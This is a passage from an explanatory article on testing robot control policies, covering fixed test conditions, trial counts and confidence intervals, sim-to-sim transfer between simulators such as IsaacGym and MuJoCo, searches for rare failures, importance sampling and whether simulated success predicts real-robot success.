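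In the MuJoCo test, the policy recovered from all five starting poses in 100 per cent of attempts without pushes. It did much worse with pushes. At 200 newtons, the robot recovered in more than half of its attempts when it started standing or squatting. When it started sitting or lying on its back, recovery fell below 25 per cent for pushes beyond 100 newtons. Pushes high on the body did more harm than low ones. Reporting only the results without pushes would have made the policy look far more robust than it was. The paper gives percentages without the number of trials, so readers cannot calculate the uncertainty of these results.

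Poddar and colleagues also report a recovery rate of 93.4 per cent over 10,000 trials in Isaac Lab. The sampling error for that many trials is only about half a percentage point, but it is less clear what counted as a recovery, because the paper states the four conditions only for the MuJoCo test. In a separate comparison of training results, 93.4 per cent is also the share of episodes that reached the time limit, while almost all the others ended because the robot had stopped rising. If the recovery rate is the same figure, it counts robots that did not get stuck, which is a weaker condition than standing still for a second.

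### Running the policy as the robot will run it

For the test, the developer has to freeze everything that training was still changing. That includes the network's weights, but usually also the normalisation of its inputs. Many training programs keep a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for every input $x$ and feed the network

$$\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If the program keeps updating the input normalisation values during the test, the policy changes from one episode to the next. If it loads the weights without those values, a joint speed that entered the network as 2 during training might enter as 4 during the test. Saving the weights and the normalisation values in the same file prevents this second problem.

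The developer should also switch off exploration noise, unless the policy will use it on the robot. Noise usually makes a policy look slightly worse, but in Bora's leg-lifting experiment it made a missing skill look partly learned. The training log showed the foot reaching 61 to 69 per cent of its target height, but without noise the foot did not lift at all. The noise had randomly changed the ankle's target by about 40 degrees, which tipped the foot on to its toe and raised its centre of mass. The foot still carried about 360 newtons, more than half the robot's weight. More training episodes would only have measured the effect of the noise more precisely. Bora recommends measuring without noise and counting the foot's height only while it carries less than 1 newton.

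The policy should act as often in the test as it will on the robot, and with the same delays. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that changing the control rate changes the system under test. Poddar and colleagues ran their policy every 20 milliseconds on the real robot. In training, they delayed its commands by 10 to 40 milliseconds, with a new delay for each episode. In the rough model above, a falling pole's lean grows by about 14 per cent during a 40-millisecond delay, before any correction can take effect. A test without the delay would make balancing easier than it is on the real robot.

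### Fixing the conditions in advance

The developer should choose the start states, commands and pass mark before seeing any results, because choosing them afterwards can unintentionally favour the policy. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting arrangements. The policies succeeded in 72 and 80 per cent of attempts overall, but both always succeeded from three arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. Testing each policy on a different mix of arrangements could therefore have made either one look far better.

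A simulator makes it easy to test every policy from the same set of start states. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* does this with random seeds. The states in the set also have to differ from one another. If the policy and the simulator are both deterministic, 100 runs from the same start state will all give the same result.

The difficulty settings from training are a poor choice for the test because they can change without the developer noticing. When Bora loaded a checkpoint to teach the humanoid a new skill, the average terrain level fell from 5.6 to 3.5 because the checkpoint did not store it. Success rates measured before and after the reload would have been for different tasks. Bora therefore recommends comparing policies only under one fixed set of conditions.

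Fixed conditions can still be unrepresentative. Bora tested how well the humanoid withstood pushes by resetting many simulated robots together, waiting a fixed time and pushing them all at once. From one side, 88 per cent fell after a push that changed their speed by 0.5 metres per second, but only 50 per cent fell after one of 2.0 metres per second. The robots had all started walking together, so each push hit them at the same point in their stride, and a robot falls much more easily at some points than at others. Adding more robots would not have helped, because they would have been at the same point too.

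Bora then pushed each robot at a random time within a one-second window, which is longer than one step cycle. Stronger pushes now caused more falls, as one would expect:

| Robots that fell | Push of 0.5 m/s | Push of 1.0 m/s | Push of 1.5 m/s | Push of 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While standing | 10% | 38% | 44% | 62% |
| While walking | 3% | 27% | 35% | 47% |

The way a test program combines results can also hide failures. Bora's program looked for the strongest push that caused no falls in at least one direction, so it reported a clean result even though 38 per cent of the robots fell when pushed from another direction. A claim that a robot withstands a push from every side should be based on the direction in which it performs worst. Like Bora's findings about rewards, all of these findings come from one simulated robot and one training seed.

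### How many trials are enough?

The success rate in a test is only an estimate of the policy's true success rate. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If the policy succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent trials, the ends of the interval are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Unlike the simplest textbook formula, it does not shrink to a single point when every trial succeeds or every trial fails.

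| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 46 of 50 | 92% | 81% to 97% |
| 92 of 100 | 92% | 85% to 96% |
| 920 of 1,000 | 92% | 90% to 94% |

The developer should compare the pass mark with the lower end of the confidence interval, not with the observed rate. If the robot must succeed at least 90 per cent of the time, 92 successes in 100 trials are not enough, because the interval extends below 90 per cent. In 200 trials, the policy would need at least 189 successes. A policy with a true success rate of 95 per cent would reach 189 only about 70 per cent of the time, so a developer who wants to avoid rejecting good policies needs more trials.

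If every trial succeeds, the calculation is simpler. A policy with success rate $p$ succeeds in all $n$ trials with probability $p^n$. For 20 trials, this probability is 5 per cent when $p$ is about 0.86, so a developer who sees 20 successes in 20 trials can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is at least about 86 per cent. *Physical AI* gives a lower bound of 83.2 per cent for the same result because it uses a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5 per cent chance of error at the lower end. The one-sided bound suits a developer who only wants to know how low the success rate might be.

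Showing that failures are rare takes many more trials. To be 95 per cent confident that a policy fails less than 1 per cent of the time, the developer needs 299 trials without a failure, the smallest $n$ for which $0.99^n \le 0.05$. A policy that fails on average once in 200 attempts meets the requirement, but would pass this test only 22 per cent of the time. If the test allows one failure, it needs 473 trials.

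The developer has to choose between these plans beforehand. Suppose someone plans 299 trials, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473. A policy that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time would now have about a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent, because it has a second chance to pass. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, describe this as a form of p-hacking, repeating or adjusting an analysis until the result looks significant. Their test for comparing two policies lets the developer check the results after every trial and stop early, but the developer must still fix the permitted error rate and the maximum number of trials in advance. It needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials than earlier tests of this kind.

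Comparing two policies usually takes more trials than checking one. According to *Physical AI*, a test that can tell a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one 80 per cent of the time needs about 356 trials per policy. Giving both policies the same start states can reduce the number of trials needed. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points, assuming the two policies get different results in 30 per cent of the pairs.

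Published tests are often much smaller. Only 70 of the 113 papers in Abuelsamen's survey state how many trials a success rate is based on. Among those that give a number of real-robot trials per condition, the most common number is ten. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), another survey, found that papers typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition without confidence intervals.

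These numbers are understandable on a real robot, where someone has to reset the scene after every attempt, but they are harder to justify in simulation. *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, uses ten episodes per task and warns that this leaves a result near 50 per cent uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. It recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* uses 200.

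The interval describes only one checkpoint, however many trials it is based on. Kshirsagar and Rypkema could be fairly sure that their best policy succeeded between 8 and 17 per cent of the time, but two policies trained the same way with different seeds scored 5.1 and 2.6 per cent. A retrained policy therefore needs its own test.

### New seeds for the final test

A developer who uses the success rate to choose a checkpoint cannot also use it as the final result. Suppose that 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80 per cent, and each gets 100 test episodes. The highest score will be about 87 per cent on average, purely by chance. In a new test with different random seeds, that checkpoint would score about 80 per cent.

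The same thing happens when the success rate is used to decide when to stop training. By default, Scilab-RL stops when the success rate in test episodes averages at least 90 per cent over the last three epochs. Because the success rate is checked repeatedly, a lucky stretch can end training. Suppose that each epoch has ten test episodes and the policy's true success rate stays at 80 per cent. Any three epochs have about a 12 per cent chance of averaging at least 90 per cent, and the rule has at least a 73 per cent chance of stopping training within 30 epochs. The log would then show a success rate of at least 90 per cent even though the true rate was still 80 per cent, so the final test should use new episodes.

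Developers should keep the seeds for the final test out of all earlier decisions. If the policy fails and the developer changes the reward in response, those seeds have influenced training, and the next version needs new ones.

### Looking at the failures

Two policies with almost the same success rate can fail in different ways. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two policies meant to put an energy bar on a tray. The first succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and the second in 14. In six of its seven failures, the first policy failed to grasp the bar or dropped it too early. The second picked up the bar every time, but in all six of its failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. These faults need different fixes, and some users might consider one much more serious than the other.

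Sorting failures by kind also shows whether one kind is becoming more common. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, a rising success rate would have hidden the growing number of wrong-drawer errors.

The developer should watch recordings of successes as well as failures. Kshirsagar and Rypkema checked every claimed success this way. In a longer test, a random sample is more practical. If 5 per cent of the successes contain a visible fault, watching 59 of them gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

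Failed attempts can also show how close a policy came to finishing the task. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, note that a robot that completes 90 per cent of a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero. They developed a method for comparing policies that can use partial-progress scores, and found that these scores often make it possible to identify the better policy in fewer trials. The method needed up to 70 per cent fewer trials than standard tests with a fixed number of trials. Partial scores are useful for choosing between policies, but the decision to run one on the robot should still depend on whether it finishes the task, because partial scoring would give the hovering arm credit for reaching the object.

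### Is the success criterion just another proxy?

A critic can object that the success criterion may be wrong in similar ways to the reward, since both are code that stands in for what the developer wants. Abuelsamen describes a study in which a simulated hand could score better at holding objects if its fingers overlapped with them, because the object got caught inside the hand's surface and could not fall. The program recorded a physically impossible grasp as a success.

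A success criterion can also leave out something that matters. Poddar and colleagues tested their policy on the real robot ten times, and it got up every time. But in three trials, the joints then began to shake rapidly and the researchers intervened for safety. None of their four conditions for success directly limits joint shaking.

There is good reason to trust a success criterion more than the reward, even though no criterion is perfect, partly because all its conditions must be met at once. A reward adds up its terms, so a robot arm that never places the object in the tray can make up for it by collecting points for staying near the object. If the criterion requires the object to be in the tray, the arm fails whenever the object is not there, whatever else it does.

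The policy is also much less likely to exploit mistakes in the success criterion than mistakes in the reward function. Training updates the policy thousands of times to increase its reward, and each update can exploit a mistake in the reward function. If the criterion plays no part in training, the policy benefits from a mistake in it only by accident or because the reward function contains the same mistake. Using the criterion to choose the best of 20 checkpoints does favour policies that exploit it, but far more weakly than thousands of updates favour policies that exploit the reward.

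This protection weakens if the developer keeps changing the reward until the success rate goes up. Bora makes the same point about the check that hid the hip error, which was not part of the reward but still determined which policies moved on to the next level. New seeds would not help, because the mistaken criterion stays the same. Developers can reduce the risk by reserving a few checks, such as a limit on joint shaking, for use only in the final test.

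A mistake in the success criterion is also quicker to correct than a mistake in the reward. Changing the reward means training the policy again, but if the developer has saved the positions, speeds and contact forces from every test episode, a program can apply a new criterion to them in minutes. Kress-Gazit and colleagues urge researchers to publish their test recordings so that others can measure things the original researchers did not consider.

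## Whether ordinary trials in one simulator are enough

Developers disagree about which simulation tests of task success are enough. Some run many ordinary trials in the training simulator, with random start states, commands and disturbances. Others object that these trials miss rare failures and favour policies that depend on that simulator's errors. They also want to run the policy in a second simulator or have a program search for conditions that make it fail.

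Ordinary trials estimate a success rate under stated conditions, which a search for failures does not do by itself. A fast simulator can also run a great many of them. Rudin and colleagues' training run simulated 147 million steps in under twenty minutes, enough for about 147,000 full-length episodes. If a policy completed that many trials without failing, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 49,000 attempts. For a walking robot, running this many trials therefore removes much of the worry about rare failures. This approach helps less when the simulation is slow. At the speed and price of Kshirsagar and Rypkema's box-moving test, 147,000 attempts would take more than 19 days and cost about 2,600 US dollars.

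Trials can only reveal failures that the simulator can produce. If the developer never simulates a wet floor, the trials can't show how the robot copes with one. If the simulated feet grip better than real feet, every trial has the same error, and running more trials makes the estimated success rate more precise without correcting that error.

### One policy in four simulators

Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured in *PolySim* how much a success rate can depend on the simulator. They trained separate policies in three simulators to make a humanoid copy 14 recorded motions, then ran them without retraining in all three and in a fourth, MuJoCo. An attempt failed if the average position error of the humanoid's body parts exceeded half a metre at any point.

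| Trained in | Success in IsaacGym | Success in IsaacSim | Success in Genesis | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32.1% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
| IsaacSim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 60.0% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 100% | 12.1% |

All the policies scored at least 95 per cent in their own training simulators, so ordinary trials there would have shown little difference between them. In MuJoCo, their scores ranged from 4 to 50 per cent. The published rates are all consistent with a test of 140 attempts, ten for each motion, so chance cannot explain differences this large.

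In the table, the IsaacGym policies did better in MuJoCo than in IsaacSim, even though IsaacSim uses the same physics engine as IsaacGym (PhysX) and MuJoCo uses a different one. Different physics equations therefore cannot fully explain the lower scores. Motor models, contact settings and mistakes in connecting the policy to the new simulator can also lower them.

Small differences matter because each simulated step starts from the result of the last one. Lei and colleagues derive an upper limit on how far the expected return of a policy can change between two sets of physics:

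$$|J_{sim} - J_{real}| \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, L\, \Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the two in the robot's state after a single step, $L$ is how steeply the expected return changes with that state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, the fraction equals 99, so a tiny error per step could change the outcome completely. This is only an upper limit, and the actual difference in return may be far smaller if the policy corrects its own mistakes.

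Policies trained in one simulator sometimes failed in another, even when physical parameters such as friction and mass were randomised during training. For one motion, policies trained this way in either IsaacGym or IsaacSim succeeded in only 10 per cent of attempts in MuJoCo, while a policy trained in IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis together always succeeded. Across all 14 motions, however, training in the three simulators raised success in MuJoCo only from 50 per cent, with IsaacGym alone, to about 56 per cent.

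### How to run a sim-to-sim test

Gu, Wang and Chen (2024) built a sim-to-sim test into *Humanoid-Gym*, a free training package for humanoid robots. Developers train a policy in Isaac Gym, which simulates thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor, then run it in MuJoCo, which the researchers consider slower but more accurate.

The developer first exports the policy, which means saving the network and its input normalisation values in a file that other software can run. Given the same inputs, the exported network should return the same actions as the original, apart from rounding.

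Next, the joints have to be in the right order. The four-legged robot ANYmal-C has twelve motorised joints. *Towards Effective Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer via Sim-to-Sim Transfer on Quadruped Robots* moves a walking policy from IsaacLab to MuJoCo and notes that MuJoCo lists the joints leg by leg, while IsaacLab groups them by type. Without reordering, a command meant for one leg's hip would move a different joint, and the policy would read the joint positions in the wrong order.

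The motor settings must match too. Each joint's spring-like controller turns the target position into a torque:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{target} - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

where $q$ is the joint's position, $\dot q$ its speed, $K_p$ the stiffness and $K_d$ the damping. For a stationary joint 0.1 radians from its target, a stiffness of 40 gives 4 newton-metres and a stiffness of 100 gives 10. The same action would therefore push the robot two and a half times as hard.

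Timing and units are easy to overlook. In Gu and colleagues' set-up, the policy acts 100 times per second, the joint controller runs 1,000 times per second, and training includes random delays of up to 10 milliseconds. The second simulator should reproduce all three. If it outputs angles in degrees and the policy was trained on radians, the policy will treat a 30-degree bend in a joint as almost five full turns.

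Finally, the developer runs the unchanged policy from the same kinds of start state, with the same commands and success criterion, and compares the success rates.

"Unchanged" can be difficult to achieve. In the ANYmal-C experiment, the policy was unstable in MuJoCo until the researchers raised the joint stiffness from 40 to 100 and smoothed the actions:

$$a_t = 0.2\,\pi(s_t) + 0.8\,a_{t-1}$$

Here $\pi(s_t)$ is the policy's output and $a_t$ is the action that reaches the motors. When the output changes steadily, this filter makes the action lag four steps behind, which is 80 milliseconds at 50 steps per second. The robot then walked stably for 25 seconds, but with a slower and stiffer controller than the one from training. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the original controller would do on a real robot. If the developer plans to use the filter and the new stiffness on the real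 robot, they should also rerun the test in the training simulator with the altered controller.

A walk can be stable in two simulators and still differ greatly in its physical details. The peak forces on the two front feet were about 340 and 400 newtons in IsaacLab but 275 and 300 in MuJoCo, and joint positions typically differed by 0.07 to 0.40 radians, depending on the joint. A test that recorded only whether the robot fell would have counted the two walks as equally successful, although one might wear out the gears much sooner.

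Some developers add a third simulator. In *Booster Lab*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained walking and running policies for the Booster T1 humanoid. They ran each exported policy in MuJoCo, then in Webots, and only then on the robot. The Webots test used the robot model and software interface intended for deployment, so it could also reveal faults in the software around the policy.

Neither Gu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report success rates for these simulated checks. Their robots walked in the real world, but readers cannot tell how much the extra simulators contributed without knowing how many policies the checks rejected and what those policies would have done on the robot. Chen and colleagues also use failures in MuJoCo and Webots to decide what to change before retraining. This is sensible, but it makes both simulators part of development, so, like test seeds that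 have influenced the reward, they no longer provide an independent final test.

### Porting error or fragile policy?

If a policy fails in the second simulator, the policy may be fragile, or the developer may have made a mistake in moving it. *Porting NVIDIA Sonic to the AgiBot X2 Ultra*, a self-published report by Claude Opus, Chekuri and colleagues that lists an AI model as its first author, describes how easily one can be mistaken for the other. The team trained a controller for a 31-joint humanoid in IsaacLab and tested it in MuJoCo. With one checkpoint, the robot fell 2.22 seconds into a walking motion. The team spent weeks adjusting contact and motor settings before finding that part of the problem was six numbers in the wrong order.

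These six numbers describe the direction the robot should face. They are the first two columns of a rotation matrix, a 3-by-3 table that describes how an object has turned. The training program listed them row by row, but the test program listed them column by column. For a robot that should face straight ahead, the two lists are

$$(1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) \quad\text{and}\quad (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0)$$

Both lists have the same sum, the same largest value and the same overall length, so comparing these totals misses the two errors that a position-by-position check finds. The policy relies on the order used in training, so it walked in the wrong direction, at one point 179.9 degrees away from the intended one. With the order corrected, the same checkpoint lasted 12.24 seconds, and its heading error stayed below 9 degrees for the first five seconds.

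Claude Opus and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every input, position by position, for one saved robot state before adjusting any physics. The exported network needs a similar check. Software between the simulator and the network had rearranged the inputs incorrectly, and the resulting actions differed from the original network's by about 3 radians. After the correction, the difference over 150 steps was below 0.000002 radians. The researchers had already tested the software on each side of it separately, which made them too confident that the whole chain worked.

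When the inputs and outputs match, the remaining cause must lie in the simulated body, the physics or the policy. One way to find it is to copy the second simulator's settings into the training simulator one at a time until the failure appears. In Claude Opus and colleagues' experiment, the robot still completed at least 96 per cent of its motions on average after they added joint friction or changed the motor model. Replacing its solid feet with clusters of small spheres, as in the MuJoCo model, cut the average to between 41 and 66 per cent, depending on the checkpoint.

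The foot model explains only part of the problem. In MuJoCo, an early checkpoint performed acceptably and later ones became steadily worse, although they improved in the training simulator. On sphere feet in IsaacLab, the researchers' own figures show that the earliest checkpoint completed the least and fell most often. This contradicts their claim that the latest checkpoint was also the worst there, which they treat as evidence that the foot model caused the decline.

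Whether the foot mismatch was a porting error is also debatable. The two simulators contained different models of the same feet, and a real foot matches neither exactly. If a small change in foot shape makes the simulated robot fall, the real robot may also fall under the same policy. After the researchers retrained with sphere feet and the corrected inputs, the robot stayed up for the full 30 seconds in every MuJoCo test. This shows that the new policy works with the MuJoCo model, but not that it would work with a third kind of foot. Their trials on the real robot don't settle this either, because a gantry supported it.

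If a policy that already works on the real robot falls in the second simulator, the simulator or the connection to it is the likely cause. Training a policy in the second simulator also shows whether the task is possible there. In Lei and colleagues' experiments, policies trained only in IsaacGym mostly failed in IsaacSim, but policies trained in both simulators together succeeded in every attempt in both, so the motions were possible in IsaacSim.

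### What agreement between simulators proves

Policies sometimes transfer between simulators with very little loss in performance. In *UniLab*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained one policy in each of two simulators, MuJoCoUni and MotrixSim, for four tasks with a G1 humanoid. They then ran every policy in both simulators for 100 episodes. An episode counted as a success if nothing, such as a fall, ended it early.

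| Task | MotrixSim policy: own simulator → other | MuJoCoUni policy: own simulator → other |
|---|---|---|
| Walking on flat ground | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Dance | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Shuttle run | 100% → 92% | 97% → 91% |
| Wall flip | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Testing each simulator's policies in the other helps to distinguish a weak policy from a harder simulator. If MuJoCoUni were just harder, policies should do worse when moved into it and better when moved out. On the shuttle run, both policies did worse in the other simulator, which suggests that each had adapted to the one it was trained in. The evidence is thin, because chance could easily explain the drop from 97 to 91 per cent, though probably not the one from 100 to 92.

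The success rate also does not reflect a change in the wall flip. The policies' average joint position error rose by 33 per cent when they moved between simulators in one direction and by 44 per cent in the other, although no episode ended early. With a stricter criterion, the success rate might have fallen.

These policies may have transferred so much better than Lei and colleagues' for several reasons. Jia and colleagues' training software can vary masses, friction and motor strength in both simulators, whereas Lei and colleagues left out such variation in their main comparison. The motions, the simulators and the definitions of success also differed. So a developer cannot assume that either a drop of a few points or a drop of 70 points is normal.

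Both simulators could contain the same error even if their results agree perfectly. Chen and colleagues measured the torque and speed limits of the T1's motors and put them into the model they used for both training and validation. Accurate measurements make the simulation more realistic, but if a torque limit is too high, the robot will be too strong in both training and validation. The same problem arises with a wrong body mass or a loose joint that neither model includes.

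Suppose that 20 out of 100 policies depend on an error in the training simulator and would fail on the robot. Suppose also that the second simulator shares the error in half of these cases, and that all 80 sound policies pass the second test. Then 90 policies pass, of which 10 would fail on the robot, so the risk of failure falls from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent. The second test is worth running, but it removes less of the risk than two fully independent tests would.

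Shared errors also weaken the theoretical case for training in several simulators. Lei and colleagues argue that a mixture of simulators can come closer to reality than any single one, but their proof assumes that some mixture does. If every simulator makes the floor too grippy, mixing them won't produce a realistic floor.

A second simulator is more informative if its settings come from separate measurements of the real robot. Gu and colleagues moved the legs of a real humanoid and its MuJoCo model in the same wave pattern, and adjusted the model until the joint movements almost matched. In a five-second walking comparison, the knee and ankle also moved more like the real ones in MuJoCo than in Isaac Gym. These comparisons give little evidence about slippery floors or hard pushes, where a policy is most likely to fail.

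### Searching for failures

A policy that works in two simulators may still fail under a rare combination of conditions. Suppose a robot falls only if the floor is among the slipperiest 5 per cent and a push is among the strongest 5 per cent, comes from a particular tenth of all directions, and arrives during a particular tenth of the stride. Random trials would combine all four conditions once in 40,000 attempts on average. A test of 299 trials, which is enough to show that a policy fails less than 1 per cent of the time, would miss this failure more than 99 per cent of the time.

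The simplest search is a parameter sweep, which tries every combination of a fixed set of values for each condition. Ten values for each of the four conditions make 10,000 trials, which would take less than two minutes at Rudin and colleagues' simulation speed. Each additional condition multiplies the number of trials by ten, so seven conditions would need 10 million trials and almost a day. The values also have to include the extremes and be close enough together to catch brief weaknesses. Ten push times spread over a stride would probably miss a weakness that lasts for a fiftieth of the stride.

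An optimiser needs fewer trials because it searches near the conditions that almost made the robot fail. It might run 100 trials under random conditions and rank them by how far the robot tilted. It then keeps the ten worst, draws the next 100 sets of conditions from values close to those ten, and repeats. Ten rounds take 1,000 trials. This works when stronger pushes or slipperier floors gradually make the robot tilt further. If the robot falls under some conditions but barely tilts under similar ones, the optimiser can't use tilt to find the fall. It can also settle at a local optimum, as training can, so a search that finds no failure does not prove that there is none.

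A good policy may almost never come close to failing, which leaves an optimiser searching for failures with little to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues learned where failures were likely from weaker versions of the same policy, which fail more often. In simulated driving and humanoid control, this found failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing. The method depends on weak and strong versions failing under similar conditions, so it could miss a new kind of failure that appears only late in training.

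Another option is to train an adversary, a second policy that disturbs the robot at every step and earns reward when the robot fails. It can time a series of small pushes so that their effects build up, a case that a sweep over single pushes does not cover. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), Shi and colleagues showed that well-chosen sequences of small disturbances can make even robust controllers for four-legged robots fail. The adversary needs its own training run, and its reward can also be faulty, as it was for the force-applying program in Dennis and colleagues' experiment.

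An adversary may find failures that would never occur in use. A person who bumps into a robot, for example, does not adjust the push fifty times per second to match its balance. The developer can limit how strong the disturbances are and how quickly they change, but the results then depend on those limits. Running other controllers under the same conditions also helps. If one of them stays upright, the policy has a weakness worth fixing, but if all of them fall, the conditions may be too hard for the robot.

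The search can also look for the most likely failure instead of the first one it finds. Suppose sideways pushes follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the robot falls after a push of either two or four standard deviations. The smaller push is about 400 times as likely, so the search should report that one. Ranking failures this way requires a realistic estimate of how often pushes of each size occur.

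An adversary can exploit the simulator's errors as well as the controller's weaknesses, for example by making a foot sink into the floor and get stuck. Replaying the same disturbances in a second simulator is an easy way to check for this. If the robot falls there too, the weakness is more likely to be real.

### Attaching a frequency to a failure

A developer who has found a failure still doesn't know how often it will happen. A fall that needs an unusual floor and a badly timed push might occur every week in a crowded factory and never in an empty warehouse. With importance sampling, the developer can estimate the frequency without waiting for rare conditions to turn up by chance. The developer tests the dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use, then gives each result less weight to compensate.

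Let $P(x)$ be the probability of conditions $x$ in use, $Q(x)$ their probability in the test, and $F(x)$ equal 1 if the robot fails and 0 if it does not. After $n$ trials, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

For example, suppose that 1 per cent of the floors a robot walks on are slippery, but the developer makes half of the floors slippery in a test of 1,000 trials. Each slippery trial gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each dry one a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the robot falls in 50 of the 500 slippery trials and in none of the dry ones, the estimated failure rate is

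$$\hat p = \frac{50 \times 0.02}{1000} = 0.001$$

or one failure in 1,000 attempts. An ordinary test of 1,000 trials would include only about ten slippery floors, and would have a 37 per cent chance of showing no failure at all. If dry floors never cause a fall, the ordinary test would need about 53,000 trials to estimate the failure rate as precisely.

The weights can also make the estimate unstable. One fall on a dry floor would add 1.98/1000 to the estimated failure rate, tripling it. If the test left out dry floors, the estimate would exclude every failure there, and nothing in the result would show the omission.

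Importance sampling is hard to combine with an adversary that acts at every step, because the weight for an episode is then the product of the weights for all its steps. Over 1,000 steps, a weight of 0.99 per step multiplies to about 0.00004, and a weight of 1.01 to about 21,000. A few episodes can then determine the whole estimate. The method works better when a few numbers describe the conditions, such as the floor's friction and the strength, direction and timing of one push.

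The estimate also depends on how well the developer knows the conditions of use. If 3 per cent of the floors are slippery instead of 1 per cent, the same 50 falls imply a failure rate three times as high. Ordinary random trials have the same weakness, since someone has to choose how often the simulated floor is slippery. With importance sampling, the developer can correct the assumption later by recalculating the weights, without rerunning the trials.

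## Whether success in simulation predicts success on the robot

A policy that passes every simulated test, including any in a second simulator, may still fail on the robot. Some researchers expect a policy with a higher success rate in simulation to do better on hardware too. Others think simulation can show that a policy is bad, but not that it will work on the robot.

### What a pass and a failure are worth

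Suppose that half of a developer's candidate policies are ready for the robot. Ready policies pass the simulated test 95 per cent of the time. Unready ones still pass 40 per cent of the time, because the simulator leaves out whatever would make them fail. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a policy is ready after each result:

$$P(\text{ready}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{0.5\times 0.95}{0.5\times 0.95 + 0.5\times 0.40} \approx 0.70$$

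$$P(\text{ready}\mid\text{fail}) = \frac{0.5\times 0.05}{0.5\times 0.05 + 0.5\times 0.60} \approx 0.08$$

A pass raises the chance from 50 to about 70 per cent, and a failure lowers it to about 8 per cent.

With these rates, the filter view is nearly right. An unready policy is 12 times as likely to fail as a ready one, but a ready policy is only 2.4 times as likely to pass as an unready one. A pass must still raise the chance that a policy is ready if a failure lowers it, because the chances after the two results have to average out to the original 50 per cent. The disagreement is about how much a pass raises that chance.

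The answer depends on the rates. If only one candidate in ten is ready, a pass raises the chance that a policy is ready to only 21 per cent. If the simulated task is harder than the real one, and ready policies pass only 60 per cent of the time, a pass raises that chance from 50 to 60 per cent and a failure lowers it to 40. Rejecting every policy that fails would then discard 40 per cent of the ready ones.

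Developers rarely know these rates, because they seldom put a policy on the robot after it has failed in simulation. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, came close to measuring them. The study ran five policies for a cheap 3D-printed arm on the same 45 arrangements of objects, once in simulation and once on the real arm. Its totals give these counts for the 225 pairs of attempts:

| | Robot succeeded | Robot failed |
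|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 69 | 57 |
| Failure in simulation | 10 | 89 |

The robot succeeded in 35 per cent of attempts overall, in 55 per cent of those that had succeeded in simulation and in 10 per cent of those that had failed there. Of the attempts that worked on the robot, 87 per cent had succeeded in simulation, compared with 39 per cent of those that failed on the robot, close to the invented rates. However, these figures describe single attempts, not whole policies. They also combine strong and weak policies, which probably makes the simulator look more informative than it would for any one policy.

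### Thirteen checkpoints from a plateau

Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, studied how to choose which checkpoint to use once the reward has levelled off. They trained a walking policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid twice in Isaac Gym, with different random seeds and for up to 20,000 updates. They took 13 checkpoints from the plateau, had the real robot step in place with each one, and ranked them by average reward on the robot.

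They compared this ranking with several predictions. One was the training reward, and another was the average reward in MuJoCo under conditions as close as possible to the real test. For a third, they trained an adversary for each checkpoint to disturb the simulated robot, much as Shi and colleagues had done with four-legged robots. Their own proposal was a worst-case estimate calculated from the ordinary MuJoCo results.

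They tested a second group of five checkpoints on soft, slippery ground made of foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The simulation did not include these objects and instead applied forces of up to 20 newtons to the ankles and feet. Here they used two scores, the full reward and a stability score that covers only the torso's tilt and how fast it rotates. The table gives the rank correlation of each prediction with the result on the robot:

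| Prediction | Stepping in place (13 checkpoints) | Rough ground, full reward (5) | Rough ground, stability (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Negative | – | – |
| Ordinary simulation | Below 0.25 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Simulation with adversary | Below 0.25, slightly worse than ordinary | – | – |
| Worst-case estimate, best setting | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The samples are small, so these numbers are weaker evidence than they look. If 13 policies are in random order, the rank correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.29. A measured value of 0.25 is compatible with no relationship, but also with a true correlation of 0.6 or 0.7. With five policies, a random order gives −0.3 or lower about a third of the time. The perfect match is stronger evidence, since a random order has only a 1 in 120 chance of producing it.

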